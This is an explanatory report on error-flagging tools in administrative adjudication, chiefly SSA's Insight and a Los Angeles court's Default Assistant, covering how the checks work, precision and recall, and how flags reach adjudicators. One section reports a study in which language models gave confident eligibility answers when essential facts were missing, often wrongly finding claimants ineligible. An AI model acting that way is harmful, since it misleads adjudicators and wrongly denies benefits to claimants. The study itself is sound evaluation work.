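# AI tools that flag possible errors in administrative decisions: how feedback is delivered and how adjudicators respond

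## Administrative decisions, quality review and advisory tools

Error-flagging tools for administrative adjudication are computer programs that check an agency's written decisions for possible mistakes and alert the officials who draft, sign or review them. The officials can act on an alert or reject it. In administrative adjudication, a government agency rather than a court decides individual cases, such as whether a person qualifies for a disability benefit or asylum. Agencies often decide very large numbers of these cases under time pressure.

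The best documented tool of this kind is Insight, which the US Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced in 2017 for disability cases. The disability program also shows well how administrative decisions are made. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the program as the largest adjudicatory system in the United States, paying over $200 billion to 18 million people in fiscal year 2020.

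### How SSA decides a disability claim

The Social Security Act defines disability as the inability to engage in "substantial gainful activity", roughly meaning significant work for pay or profit. The cause must be a physical or mental impairment that has lasted or should last at least twelve months, or that should result in death. For adults, SSA applies this definition through five questions in a fixed order, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 404.1520* (2025) lays down:

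1. Is the claimant doing substantial gainful activity? If so, SSA denies the claim.
2. Does the claimant have a severe impairment, or combination of impairments, that meets the duration requirement? If not, SSA denies the claim.
3. Does the impairment meet or equal one of the roughly 200 on SSA's official list? If so, the claimant is disabled and the inquiry ends.
4. Can the claimant still do his or her past work? If so, the claimant is not disabled.
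5. Can the claimant do any other work that exists in significant numbers in the national economy? If so, the claimant is not disabled; if not, SSA must find disability.

Steps 4 and 5 both depend on the claimant's *residual functional capacity*, the most a person can still do in a work setting despite their limitations. At step 5 the adjudicator (the official who decides the case) also considers age, education and work experience. SSA has published medical-vocational rules, known as the "Grid Rules", that determine the outcome for many combinations of these factors.

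A claim can pass through four levels inside the agency. A state office, the Disability Determination Service, makes the initial determination, and a claimant who loses can ask for reconsideration there. The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge in SSA's Office of Hearings Operations, who considers the claim afresh and can take new evidence. The fourth is the Appeals Council, which together with its staff makes up the Office of Appellate Operations. A claimant can then sue in federal court, but most cases end before that stage.

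For a hearing decision, the judge first writes instructions for a decision writer, a staff member who turns them into a full text. The Social Security Administration's *Decision Writing Instructions* (2026), a section of the agency's procedural manual, requires the judge's instructions to state the outcome, the findings at each applicable step and the evidence for them. The residual functional capacity in the instructions must match one that the judge put to the vocational expert at the hearing, or the judge must explain the difference. The judge cannot delegate the findings to the writer.

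The writer generates the basic structure of the decision from a template, adds the findings and reasons, and sends the draft back to the judge. Under *Writing the Decision* (2017), from the Social Security Administration (SSA), the judge must then proofread the draft for wrong dates, numbers and citations, and its reasoning must reconcile any significant inconsistencies. The judge signs the decision and SSA issues it.

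If the claimant asks the Appeals Council for review, an analyst in the Office of Appellate Operations studies the decision and the record and recommends a course of action. The Council can deny or dismiss the request. If it grants review, it can issue its own decision, dismiss the request for a hearing, or send the case back to an administrative law judge (a *remand*), according to the Social Security Administration's *Bases for Appeals Council Grant Review Action* (2017).

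The judge's reading of the draft decision is thus the main safeguard before it goes out, and how carefully the judge reads depends on the time available. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) write that about 1,500 SSA judges issued more than 750,000 dispositions in 2018, or some 500 each. They suggest that caseloads this large may weaken the check on support staff's work.

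### What counts as an error

The Appeals Council defines a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and compliant with policy.

The most serious failure is a wrong outcome, meaning an award to someone who does not meet the test or a denial to someone who does. Wrong outcomes are hard to prove because the evidence is largely medical and careful adjudicators can disagree about it. Ho and colleagues cite a hearing office where one judge granted 89 percent of claims and another, with the same claimant population, granted 19 percent. A gap that wide is a reason to look closer, but it does not show which decisions were wrong.

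A finding may also lack adequate evidence or conflict with another finding in the same decision. For example, a judge might find at step 2 that a claimant has a severe anxiety disorder but then include no mental limitation in the residual functional capacity.

The remaining errors are breaches of policy or procedure. The Social Security Administration's *Error of Law* (2015) lists common examples, including using an incorrect medical-vocational rule, not addressing a medical opinion in the record, and not ruling on an objection raised at the hearing. One error can belong to all of these categories. For example, using an incorrect medical-vocational rule breaches policy, leaves the step 5 finding without support, and may reverse the result.

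Insight looks for "policy compliance and internal consistency errors", according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's report *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). A notice of such an error does not establish whether the claimant is disabled.

Ho and colleagues point out that an adjudicator who has to weigh five factors may misjudge two of them and still reach the right outcome. According to Glaze and colleagues, reviewers in SSA's Office of Appellate Operations found that nearly all errors were inadvertent, and the likely cause was mental shortcuts. Adjudicators skipped parts of the required analysis and generally still reached a result that complied with policy, but occasionally did not. This is the agency's reading of its own cases, and Gerald Ray, who co-wrote the chapter, had been a senior official in that office.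 If this reading is right, flawed reasoning deserves correction even when the outcome is sound, because the same shortcut will produce a wrong outcome in some later case.

### Why remand rates are a poor measure of quality

Counting remands is the obvious way to count errors. SSA has used remands to identify which issues and offices cause trouble, but they have several defects as a measure of overall quality.

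Appeals are a skewed sample of decisions. Claimants who won have no reason to appeal, so mistaken awards rarely come up for review. Many claimants who lost have no lawyer or give up.

A judge decides which facts are more likely than not, but the Appeals Council reviews only whether a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate. Under the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Law Judge's Action, Findings, or Conclusions Not Supported by Substantial Evidence* (2017), the Council's refusal to review a decision does not mean that it agrees. When the Council considers reviewing a case on its own motion, it ordinarily leaves the decision alone if the result would stay the same. A poorly reasoned decision with a tolerable outcome can therefore be absent from the remand figures.

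Remands can also overstate the number of errors. The Council may grant review because a claimant has produced new and material evidence, even though the judge may have made no mistake on the original record. Reviewers differ in strictness, so a rise in remands may reflect a change in the reviewers rather than in the decisions.

### Human quality review

Agencies have long had people check decisions separately from any appeal by the claimant. The Social Security Administration (SSA) does this at several points. SSA (2025) told a conference of claimants' representatives that its reviewers check determinations by the state offices. In the hearing offices, quality review specialists examine draft decisions before the judge issues them. A division of the Office of Appellate Operations reviews a random sample of favorable hearing decisions before SSA pays any money.

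That last program covered 1.6 percent of favorable hearing decisions in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, according to the Inspector General. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals about veterans' benefits, sampled 5 percent of its original decisions for more than fifteen years.

The percentages are low mainly because review takes so much expert time. A reviewer needs long experience of the subject and has to go through a record that may be voluminous, which leaves less time for deciding cases. Ho and colleagues cite a 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that productivity pressure made it hard for SSA's quality staff to carry out their reviews. A small random sample of decisions is enough to give a fair estimate of the error rate, and it can show which mistakes recur and where training might help, but it doesn't help claimants whose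 flawed decisions fall outside the sample.

Automated flagging appeals to agencies that make hundreds of thousands of decisions a year mainly because a program can check every draft at little extra cost per case. However, it can check only for the kinds of error its designers built it to detect.

### Four kinds of software

Agencies use software for very different jobs in adjudication, and the risks depend on the job. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) orders possible uses in unemployment insurance by how much they would probably influence the outcome, from simple text recognition to full automation. Four kinds of use are relevant here.

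Some software grants or denies a claim, or settles an issue within it, without a person's review. Martin and colleagues include in this category Michigan's unemployment fraud system, which falsely accused thousands of recipients.

Other software produces a preliminary assessment of the merits of a claim and recommends an outcome. The adjudicator therefore starts with a proposed answer and reviews it.

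A program can also rank or group cases for attention. The Office of Appellate Operations built a model that used data about pending hearing cases to estimate the probability of an award. Staff generally worked the likeliest awards first, and the office withheld the estimates from adjudicators to avoid prejudicing them. SSA officials reported that the model picked out about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate was 2.5 to 3 percent, but that it was still useful for moving strong claims up the queue. An error of that size made the queue less efficient, but it would be alarming in software that decided claims.

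This report covers software that flags possible errors in drafted decisions. A *flag* is a notice that a particular part of the decision may contain an error. Insight checks for roughly 30 quality issues and is designed not to decide any element of a claim or advise a specific remedy. Decision writers and judges can run it on a draft while they can still change the text, and Appeals Council analysts run it on decisions that judges have already issued.

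Martin and colleagues put error-checking toward the low-influence end of their scale, below the grouping of cases. This placement is their judgment about typical uses, not a measurement. It is reasonable for a flag on a mistyped date, but less so for a flag on the wrong medical-vocational rule, since the correct rule may turn a denial into an award. A flag's influence also depends on how people respond to it.

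### An invented case

An example makes the basic terms easier to define. Ms. Reyes, an invented claimant, is 56, has worked in a warehouse, and claims benefits for a back injury and depression. The judge concludes that she can no longer do warehouse work but can do lighter jobs, and the decision writer drafts a denial.

The draft contains four errors. At step 5 it applies the medical-vocational rule for a younger age group, although the rule for her own age would require a finding that she is disabled. It calls her depression severe at step 2 but includes no mental limitation in her residual functional capacity. It ignores an opinion from her psychiatrist. It also cites a clinic note as showing that she can lift 20 pounds, when the figure in the note is 10.

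The writer runs a tool that compares the draft with basic case data, such as Ms. Reyes's date of birth, but has no access to the medical file. The tool raises three flags. The two about the age rule and the depression are correct. The third, for omitting how long Ms. Reyes can stand and walk, is a *false flag*, because the draft covers this in wording that the software did not recognize. The tool does not flag the errors involving the psychiatrist's opinion and the clinic note, so these are *missed errors*.

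*Precision* is the share of flags that point to real errors, and *recall* is the share of real errors that the tool flags:

- precision = correct flags / all flags = 2/3, or about 67 percent
- recall = correct flags / all real errors = 2/4, or 50 percent

In practice, an agency would calculate precision and recall over many decisions. Precision is easier to measure because a reviewer only has to check the flags. To measure recall, a reviewer has to read whole decisions, and often the files behind them, to find errors the tool missed.

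*Remediation* means correcting a confirmed error. A writer can fix a wrong date in seconds, but can't correct the two real errors that the tool flagged in Ms. Reyes's case, because only the judge can make findings. The judge has to redo step 5 under the correct rule, which changes the outcome, and either add a mental limitation or reconsider whether the depression is severe.

*Undue deference* means relying on the tool when checking for oneself would have revealed the mistake. It takes two forms. One is following a wrong flag. If the writer accepts the flag about standing and walking and inserts a second, different limit, a passage that was sound now contradicts itself. The other is assuming the draft has no errors beyond those flagged. If the judge corrects the two real errors, sees no further flags and signs without opening the medical file, the decision still omits the psychiatrist's opinion.

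Both mistakes may stem from *automation bias*, psychologists' term for the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves. They may also stem from lack of time, since a judge with a full docket might have signed the draft unread even if the agency had no tool. *Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For Ms. Reyes, that would mean acting on the flags about her age and her depression, dismissing the one about standing and walking, and still comparing the draft with the medical file.

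## How a tool finds possible errors in a decision

An error-flagging program compares a decision with something else, such as another passage of the same decision, a list of findings that every decision must contain, or data about the case. Insight does this with fixed rules and fairly simple machine learning. Newer tools use *large language models*, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions about documents in ordinary language. A language model can process the documents in a case file, whereas Insight uses the decision and a limited set of stored data, so the two designs detect different errors.

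### How Insight checks a decision

Glaze and colleagues describe Insight as it stood in 2022. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it in 2015 and was still responsible for it when the chapter appeared. The description therefore comes from the tool's creator, though SSA staff use the tool on real cases.

When someone runs Insight on a decision, the program first extracts the findings and reasons from the text. It then retrieves data about the claimant and the claim from SSA's case systems. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, these data include the claimant's date of birth, the filing date and the *alleged onset date*, when the claimant says he or she became unable to work. Finally, Insight checks for quality issues. An inventory entry from the Social Security Administration (2024) gives a similar description and adds that the features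 depend on several language-processing and AI packages.

Some checks need only a lookup, such as whether a regulation cited in the decision exists. Others combine several facts from the text. For the contradiction in Ms. Reyes's draft, a suitable rule would be:

*Flag the decision if it finds a severe mental impairment at step 2 and includes no mental limitation in the residual functional capacity.*

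This rule is easy to apply once the program has both facts, but extracting them is harder. One judge may write that a claimant has trouble concentrating, and another that she can do only simple, routine tasks. A search for set phrases finds only the common wordings. Developers can therefore train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort passages into categories, in this case those that state a mental limitation and those that don't. Insight uses both methods, and some of its checks search for set phrases first, then use a classifier if the search fails.

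A classifier typically produces a probability, and the developers choose how high it must be to count as a yes. Under the rule above, a strict cutoff causes false flags because the program misses limitations the judge did include, while a lenient one causes missed errors because it counts vague passages as limitations. Developers have to decide which mistake is worse for each check.

A single extraction mistake can also produce several false flags. If the program misreads the name of an impairment, every check that relies on that name may go wrong. An adjudicator might reasonably take three flags as three separate reasons to doubt the decision when they all have the same cause.

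### A worked example: the age rule

Among other things, Insight checks whether an age-related regulation cited in the decision applies to the claimant. Suppose that Ms. Reyes was born on March 10, 1969, says she became unable to work on May 1, 2024, and receives a decision on September 1, 2025. Suppose also that the medical-vocational rule in the draft covers claimants only up to age 54. The check could run as follows:

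1. Extract the rule number from the step 5 passage.
2. Look up the ages that the rule covers.
3. Retrieve Ms. Reyes's date of birth from the case system.
4. Calculate her age at the start and end of the period at issue, which gives 55 and 56.
5. Compare these ages with the rule. Neither fits, so the program raises a flag.

The Inspector General's report confirms that Insight calculates the claimant's age at the start and end of the period. Both ages matter because a claimant can move into an older age group while the claim is pending. A rule for the younger group might then be correct for the earlier months, and a check that used only the claimant's age on the day of the decision would wrongly flag its use.

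The program could not make this comparison from the draft alone if the draft omitted her age or gave it wrongly. Glaze and colleagues call the stored date of birth "ground truth", meaning a fact from outside the decision that a program can check the text against. But stored data can be wrong too. If a clerk entered the wrong birth year, the program would flag a mismatch even though the draft was correct. The same problem affects checks against the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government catalogue of jobs and their physical demands. The government has not updated it since the 1990s, so some entries no longer describe how people do those jobs.

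The age check also covers only one of the factors the rule depends on. If the judge overestimated how much Ms. Reyes can lift, the draft might cite a rule that fits her age but applies to people who can lift more, and the check would not detect the error.

### What made these checks possible

SSA could build Insight partly because disability decisions are uniform. The template that decision writers use always produces a heading for the step 1 finding, then one for step 2, and so on. A program can therefore locate each finding without interpreting the whole document. Glaze and colleagues write that this made it much simpler to extract information precisely.

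Decisions that lack this structure are harder to check. According to the Inspector General, in November 2018 staff could not yet use Insight on dismissals or partially favorable decisions. SSA planned to require the tool for unfavorable decisions, with exceptions that included paper cases and decisions written without the standard templates. An agency whose adjudicators write without a standard format would have to standardize its decisions first or accept less reliable extraction.

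SSA had also turned much of its policy into explicit steps. Members of the Appeals Council drew up a decision tree of the routes through the five-step process, with about 2,000 possible types of decision. Each route requires certain findings. For example, a denial at step 4 must include a finding that the claimant can do past work but needs no finding about other jobs. If a draft fits none of the routes, it probably lacks a required finding or contains two incompatible findings.

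The Council used the tree to build an electronic form for its analysts. Before that, they had mostly written free-form descriptions of the problems in a case, and their approaches varied. Analysts now answered a fixed series of questions, and the form stored their answers, including the reasons for remands. The answers gave SSA a baseline for judging the quality of disability analysis, which later helped in developing Insight's flags. The Office of Appellate Operations also made hundreds of changes to its procedural guidance. This work had to come first because programmers can't write a precise rule from a vague instruction.

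The classifiers needed past decisions that experts had labelled. An expert might mark, for instance, every passage that states a mental limitation. Developers used SSA's case data to choose which decisions to label, so the experts did not have to search at random. Labelling still took experienced lawyers away from deciding cases. Insight now produces additional structured data that SSA did not previously have, according to *INSIGHT*, a federal data catalogue entry updated in March 2025.

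Labels also limit what a classifier can learn. Glaze and colleagues warn that SSA's past decisions may be inconsistent because staff have used different shortcuts. A model trained on inconsistent decisions will tend to reproduce the inconsistency. Glaze and colleagues suggest first improving human decisions through staff training and narrower tools, then using the better decisions as training data.

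### The Default Assistant: a language model with a checklist

Hand-written rules become hard to maintain when the facts vary widely or the documents have no common format. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed for that situation. The Default Assistant, a court tool built with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, checks the documents that a party files rather than a judge's draft decision. The researchers tested it in an experiment with law students, not on live cases.

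A court can grant a *default judgment* when the defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court, only 6 percent of defendants respond, so usually nobody challenges the plaintiff's documents. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10 percent should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32 percent contained errors that the plaintiff should have had to correct before the court granted judgment.

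The assistant covers cases brought by debt buyers, companies that purchase unpaid debts and sue to collect them. With lawyers and judges from the court, the researchers identified seven requirements, such as proof that the defendant agreed to the debt and a documented chain of ownership from the original lender to the plaintiff. They then split the requirements into smaller questions. For example, the requirement on the date of the last payment has three parts:

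- The complaint must state the date of the last payment.
- Evidence in a sworn declaration must support that date.
- The plaintiff must have filed the complaint within four years of the supported date.

Suppose a plaintiff files a complaint in March 2024 and gives the last payment date as December 4, 2022, but the attached account statement shows December 4, 2019. The complaint passes the first test because it states a date. It fails the other two because the account statement contradicts that date and the plaintiff filed more than four years after the 2019 payment.

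The assistant first converts the filings, which average about 55 pages and include scanned images, into text and stores it page by page. For each question, it retrieves the four or ten pages that match best, and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, selects quotations and tables from them. Before the model writes its answer, a separate program searches for each selected passage in the original file, discards any it cannot find, and replaces the rest with text copied directly from the file. The model uses the remaining passages to write a short explanation and mark the question "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". It can also use its answers to earlier questions, which is necessary when the filing deadline depends on the payment date.

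Language models can invent quotations, and this procedure guards against that, but the model can still misinterpret a genuine one. A quotation also cannot prove that something is absent from the file. If the software fails to retrieve the page with the payment record, the assistant may wrongly report that the evidence is missing. Worledge and colleagues found that such retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases they used for development.

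The assistant combines its answers with a logical AND, so a requirement counts as satisfied only if every part is satisfied:

requirement satisfied = part 1 AND part 2 AND part 3

One wrong "Not Satisfied" is therefore enough to flag a sound filing. Suppose that each of the three answers has a 97 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The assistant passes a sound filing only if all three answers are right, so it passes 91 percent of sound filings (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97) and wrongly flags the other 9 percent. If a filing fails one part, the assistant misses the defect only when it gets that part wrong and the other two right, which happens 3 percent of the time (0.03 × 0.97 × 0.97).

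In this invented example the tool misses few errors, but its precision can still be low when defects are rare. If 50 of 1,000 filings were defective, the tool would flag about 49 of those 50 and about 83 sound filings, so only 37 percent of its flags would be correct. In practice the answers are not independent, since they often rely on the same page or date, but splitting a requirement into more parts still creates more opportunities for a false flag.

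Worledge and colleagues also tested whether the assistant's accuracy depended on the defendant's apparent race or gender. They replaced the names in 155 case files with names associated with particular racial groups and genders, and ran each case eight times. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This suggests that names had little effect on accuracy, but addresses or spending patterns might still affect it.

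### Errors that each design can and cannot detect

| Error | Insight | Default Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two statements contradict each other | Yes, within the decision, if SSA has built a check for it | Yes, between the plaintiff's documents |
| A required element is missing | Yes, if the template or policy calls for a specific finding | Yes, if the checklist includes the element |
| A statement conflicts with the record | Only for stored data such as the date of birth | Yes, for facts in the filings |
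| Nobody obtained important evidence | No | It can report that a required document is missing, but not what the document would show |
| The decision-maker believed the wrong person | No | No |
| The decision-maker weighed the evidence plausibly but wrongly | No | No |

The two missed errors in Ms. Reyes's case, the misquoted clinic note and the ignored psychiatrist's opinion, can be found only by checking her medical file. A program that searched the file could in principle detect both by comparing the figure in the draft with the note and checking whether the draft discusses every medical opinion in the file. But the Default Assistant's performance on 55 pages of financial documents is weak evidence of how well a similar tool would handle a long medical file, where relevant facts may be scattered and doctors may disagree.

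Glaze and colleagues accept that tools like Insight would need the same information as human adjudicators to match their accuracy and breadth. SSA has plans that may go in this direction. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, an undated summary of a federally funded project, lists flagging possible problems in decision rationales as one of the project's expected benefits. The project also includes improving an SSA tool for analysing medical language.

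More documents would not solve every problem. If no one asked Ms. Reyes's former employer what her job involved, the file contains no answer to compare with the judge's finding. Credibility is also difficult to check, because a judge who disbelieves her account of her pain may be relying on her testimony at the hearing. A tool can check that the judge gave reasons and that the cited records exist, but these checks do not establish whether Ms. Reyes was telling the truth.

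Errors in weighing evidence can be similarly hard to detect. Suppose two doctors disagree, and the judge follows the one who examined Ms. Reyes only once and gives an explanation that addresses everything policy requires. An experienced reviewer might conclude that the judge was wrong, but the decision would contain no gap or contradiction for a rule to detect. A language model could offer a different view of the evidence, but that would go beyond checking for errors and come closer to recommending an outcome.

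Consistency checks also miss a mistaken finding when the rest of the decision is consistent with it. They will flag the decision of a less careful judge who makes the same mistake but contradicts it later, so the number of flags is a poor guide to how wrong a decision is.

### When the facts are insufficient

Sometimes the file lacks a fact needed to tell whether a finding is right. The Default Assistant has no separate answer for this, so its designers treat unclear items as "Not Satisfied" to make sure staff look at them. That is sensible in a debt case, where the plaintiff must supply the evidence and a gap is itself a defect. In a benefit case, the agency may need to ask more questions before deciding, and treating the gap as a failure could make missing information a reason to deny the claim.

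Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, studied this problem in unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. With access to the Colorado labor department's guidance for adjudicators, they wrote 250 questions about eligibility and the governing law, using invented scenarios rather than real claims. They deliberately left essential facts out of 56 percent of the questions, for which the correct response was "inconclusive".

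The researchers gave the same legal materials to four AI products: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and Google's NotebookLM. With a standard prompt, the systems correctly answered 84 to 90 percent of the cases with complete facts. They averaged only 15 percent on cases with missing facts, because they usually gave a definite answer anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that the claimant was ineligible in 94 of the 139 incomplete cases, though none contained a disqualifying fact. Every system had the relevant law and did well when the facts were complete, so a lack of legal knowledge does not explain the low scores on incomplete cases.

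When the researchers gave GPT 5.2 more explicit instructions to withhold an answer if critical facts were missing, its accuracy on incomplete cases rose from 30 to 90 percent. Its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent because it declined to answer some questions that it had enough information to decide.

Afane and colleagues then separated the question of whether the facts are sufficient from the question of who should win. Their method, SPEC, begins by extracting a checklist of legal requirements from the guidance. Next, it compares each requirement with the stated facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. A further step reviews these markings and considers whether each gap could change the outcome. In their notation, *R* is the set of requirements, *F* the facts and *G* the set of gaps:

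*G* = {*r* in *R* : *r* is not satisfied by *F*}

The system may decide only if no critical gap remains. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing information. It does not treat silence as proof that something did not happen, and it counts conflicting accounts from the worker and the employer as a gap if the outcome depends on them.

One example concerns a worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when the usual local rate was $32 to $38. The size of the cut suggests it was unreasonable. But Colorado's guidance also tells adjudicators to consider whether the employer cut only this worker's pay or everyone's, and the description does not include that fact. A useful response would identify this as a question to ask the employer.

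SPEC was right in 89 percent of both complete and incomplete cases. Much of this accuracy came from the separate review step. When the researchers merged that step with the fact comparison, accuracy on incomplete cases dropped to 70 percent. Afane and colleagues acknowledge that real files are likely to be harder than these scenarios. A real claimant may give a vague account rather than none, and people may disagree about whether a missing fact is relevant.

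Afane and colleagues tested systems that decide eligibility, but the problem also applies to tools that flag errors. Suppose a draft denies benefits because the claimant quit without good reason, and the file does not show whether she complained to her employer first. A tool that can only pass or reject the finding would give an answer the file does not support. An accurate flag would identify the missing fact. The tool would also have to separate unresolved conflicts from those an adjudicator has already settled, for example by hearing both sides and explaining why one was more convincing.

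### Who checks that a flag is legally correct

Unlike a flag on a mistyped date, a flag on a missing mental limitation involves a legal judgment, because it assumes that every severe mental impairment should lead to a limitation in the residual functional capacity. If policy allows exceptions, the flag will sometimes be wrong even when the software has extracted every finding correctly. The applicable law can also vary by region. When a federal appeals court departs from SSA's national policy, SSA may issue a ruling on how its staff should apply the court's decision, and Insight provides links to the relevant rulings.

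Someone therefore has to confirm that each check reflects current law and policy. The Office of Appellate Operations developed Insight. Experts in that office assembled the policy links that come with Insight's flags, and other teams there reviewed the links. However, the Inspector General's 2019 audit found that SSA's Office of Retirement and Disability Policy, which leads on program policy for the whole agency, had not reviewed the flags for accuracy or consistency with disability policy. In November 2018, SSA had no immediate plans to consult the policy office about the existing flags, although it had begun taking steps to collaborate.

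The Inspector General recommended that the policy office review the flags. SSA agreed in April 2019 and said it would complete the review that fiscal year. It planned to consider the results and other analysis before requiring staff to run Insight on unfavorable decisions. Glaze and colleagues do not mention the review in their 2022 account, so it is unclear from that account whether the policy office completed it or whether any flags changed.

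Glaze and colleagues write that SSA's earlier work to clarify policy made users more likely to agree with Insight's checks. Agreement makes a tool easier to introduce, but it is weak evidence that the checks are legally correct, since an entire office can share a mistaken interpretation. Offices within an agency can also disagree. One user told the Inspector General that Insight had flagged the residual functional capacity in a decision that complied with feedback from the Office of Appellate Operations. The report does not establish who was right, but a judge in that position would have to choose between following the flag and following the office that reviews the judge's decisions.

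For the Default Assistant, lawyers and judges from the Los Angeles court helped write the requirements and revised them several times before Worledge and colleagues measured the tool's accuracy. Three law students then independently applied the resulting guidelines to each case, and the researchers took the majority answer as correct. The students' initial agreement ranged from 88 to 100 percent, depending on the requirement, so some questions about the documents had no obvious answer even with detailed written instructions.

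Legal approval of a tool's questions can also become outdated. Some judges at the Los Angeles court were considering interpreting the rules on hearsay, meaning statements made outside court that a party offers as proof, more strictly. The designers made it possible to add, edit or remove each requirement separately, but they warn that software can still entrench an institution's existing practice. Each time the court changes its criteria, someone must rewrite the affected questions and check that the new versions are correct.

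## How feedback reaches the adjudicator

A legally correct flag may do little good if the person who sees it cannot change the finding or if the agency has already issued the decision. An agency that introduces an error-flagging tool must decide when feedback appears, who receives it, what it contains, how much work it takes to accept or dismiss, and how many flags people see. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from real cases at SSA and from people who ran or used its programs. It covers what SSA did, but seldom how another design would have performed.

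### When the feedback arrives

Some feedback comes before a decision is drafted. *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program* (Ray and Sklar, 2019) describes several tools that work this way. Ray and Sklar were both senior SSA executives, and they write about programs they ran. The template for hearing decisions, for example, contains reminders to give reasons for each finding. The reminders are the same in every case, whether or not any reasons are missing, so writers can easily stop noticing them.

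SSA also built an electronic "Bench Book" that took judges through the hearing and the decision in the order that policy requires. In principle, this let a judge notice an unexplored issue while the claimant was still in the room. Several hundred judges used it at its peak, but they had to spend a lot of time entering data in the early version. SSA had hoped that support staff would take over much of this work, but by 2019 that had not fully happened.

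Insight avoids the data entry because it reads text that staff have to write anyway, but it can't start until they have written it. The Social Security Administration, in an undated inventory of its AI systems, describes Insight's alerts as "real-time" and says that staff can fix problems before the case moves to another reviewer or to the claimant. But one user told the SSA Office of the Inspector General that most of the feedback came when the case was already complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision, which added to the processing time. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the alerts appear within seconds of running the program, but a check that compares two findings can't work until the draft contains both.

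The Inspector General's 2018 survey suggests that the timing mattered to users. Of the 70 hearing-office staff who had used Insight, 7 said it made their work faster and 16 said it made it slower. Of the 204 users in the appeals office, 75 said faster and 15 said slower. This is probably because appeals analysts only have to identify problems in someone else's decision, while decision writers have to fix them. These are users' own impressions, and fewer than half of those surveyed responded. Still, the hearing-office result was awkward for SSA, which had extended Insight to hearings as part of a plan to reduce its backlog and had promised to judge new technology by whether it shortened waiting times.

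If a flag appears just before the judge signs the decision, the decision can still change, but the hearing is over. Suppose the judge in Ms. Reyes's case sees the flag about her depression and adds a mental limitation to her residual functional capacity. The revised capacity may not match any that the judge described to the vocational expert. If it doesn't, the judge has to explain the difference or obtain more evidence, when one more question at the hearing would have been enough.

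Correcting an error takes even more work on appeal, because the analyst sees flags on a decision that SSA has already issued, and a confirmed error may lead to a remand and a second hearing. Feedback at this stage also depends on someone bringing the case to the Appeals Council. If Ms. Reyes gives up after the denial, probably no one will run the tool on her decision.

### Who receives it

For decades, judges and decision writers at SSA each worked alone and passed cases along in a process that Glaze and colleagues compare to an assembly line. Insight lets the writer find problems before handing the draft back. This works well for clerical errors such as a wrong date.

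It works less well when the problem is in the judge's findings. A writer who sees the flag about Ms. Reyes's depression should take it to the judge. A writer in a hurry might instead add a phrase about "simple, routine tasks" to the residual functional capacity, which removes the contradiction and the flag. The judge would then receive a consistent draft containing a limitation the judge never found, with no sign of the original problem. No published SSA data show how often this happens, if it does, but the risk exists whenever the person who sees the flag has less authority than the person who made the error.

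Sending every flag to the judge would prevent this, but judges, who each decide about 500 cases a year, would also have to look at minor errors such as mistyped dates. An agency could instead leave clerical errors to the writer and send any flag that concerns a finding to both the writer and the judge, showing the judge what the writer changed in response. In answer to an open question at the end of the Inspector General's survey, eight respondents from SSA hearing offices said that judges should use Insight.

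Managers may also receive the feedback. If writers believe that their supervisors count flags, they may avoid running the tool on difficult drafts, or reword passages until the flags disappear. Glaze and colleagues suggest that an agency that logs how its staff work could promise not to use the data in performance evaluations. But supervisors could otherwise use the same data to see which writers need help.

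### What a flag contains

The simplest flag is a bare alert, such as "possible error in residual functional capacity". The user has to find the passage, work out what might be wrong with it and look up the policy, and may skip all of these steps if short of time.

According to Ray and Sklar, Insight produces a short report of potential problems, with links to the wording in question and to the relevant policy. It does not propose corrections. SSA trains its staff to treat a flag as the starting point for their own analysis, and Glaze and colleagues write that the interface explicitly reminds them to do so.

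A link to a passage saves time, but it may also send the user to the wrong place. In Ms. Reyes's draft, the severe impairment at step 2 contradicts the missing limitation in the residual functional capacity, and the judge may have been wrong about either. If the flag links only to the residual functional capacity, the user will probably assume that the mistake is there. A flag about a contradiction should therefore link to both passages.

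Ray and Sklar had a similar concern about another SSA project, which highlighted wording in medical reports that resembled the agency's list of disabling impairments. Medical files usually contain conflicting evidence, and they feared adjudicators under time pressure would rely on the highlighted parts and neglect the rest, which could increase improper payments. The two experienced officials did not test this prediction.

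The third option is to propose a correction. This helps with a mistyped date, because the user can quickly check the suggestion against the file. But a proposed sentence limiting Ms. Reyes's residual functional capacity to simple tasks would in effect be a finding by the software. It would also be the easiest text for the judge to adopt, since writing anything else would require thinking through the medical evidence.

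The wording of a flag also affects how easily a user can check it. A user can confirm "The residual functional capacity contains no mental limitation" by reading one paragraph, but "Residual functional capacity error" is a legal conclusion that may be wrong even if the paragraph contains no such limitation. In November 2018, SSA told the Inspector General that it would improve its training and messages about the precise meaning and limits of each flag, which it expected would improve users' opinion of the tool's accuracy. Experiments have studied whether fuller explanations also help people reject wrong advice.

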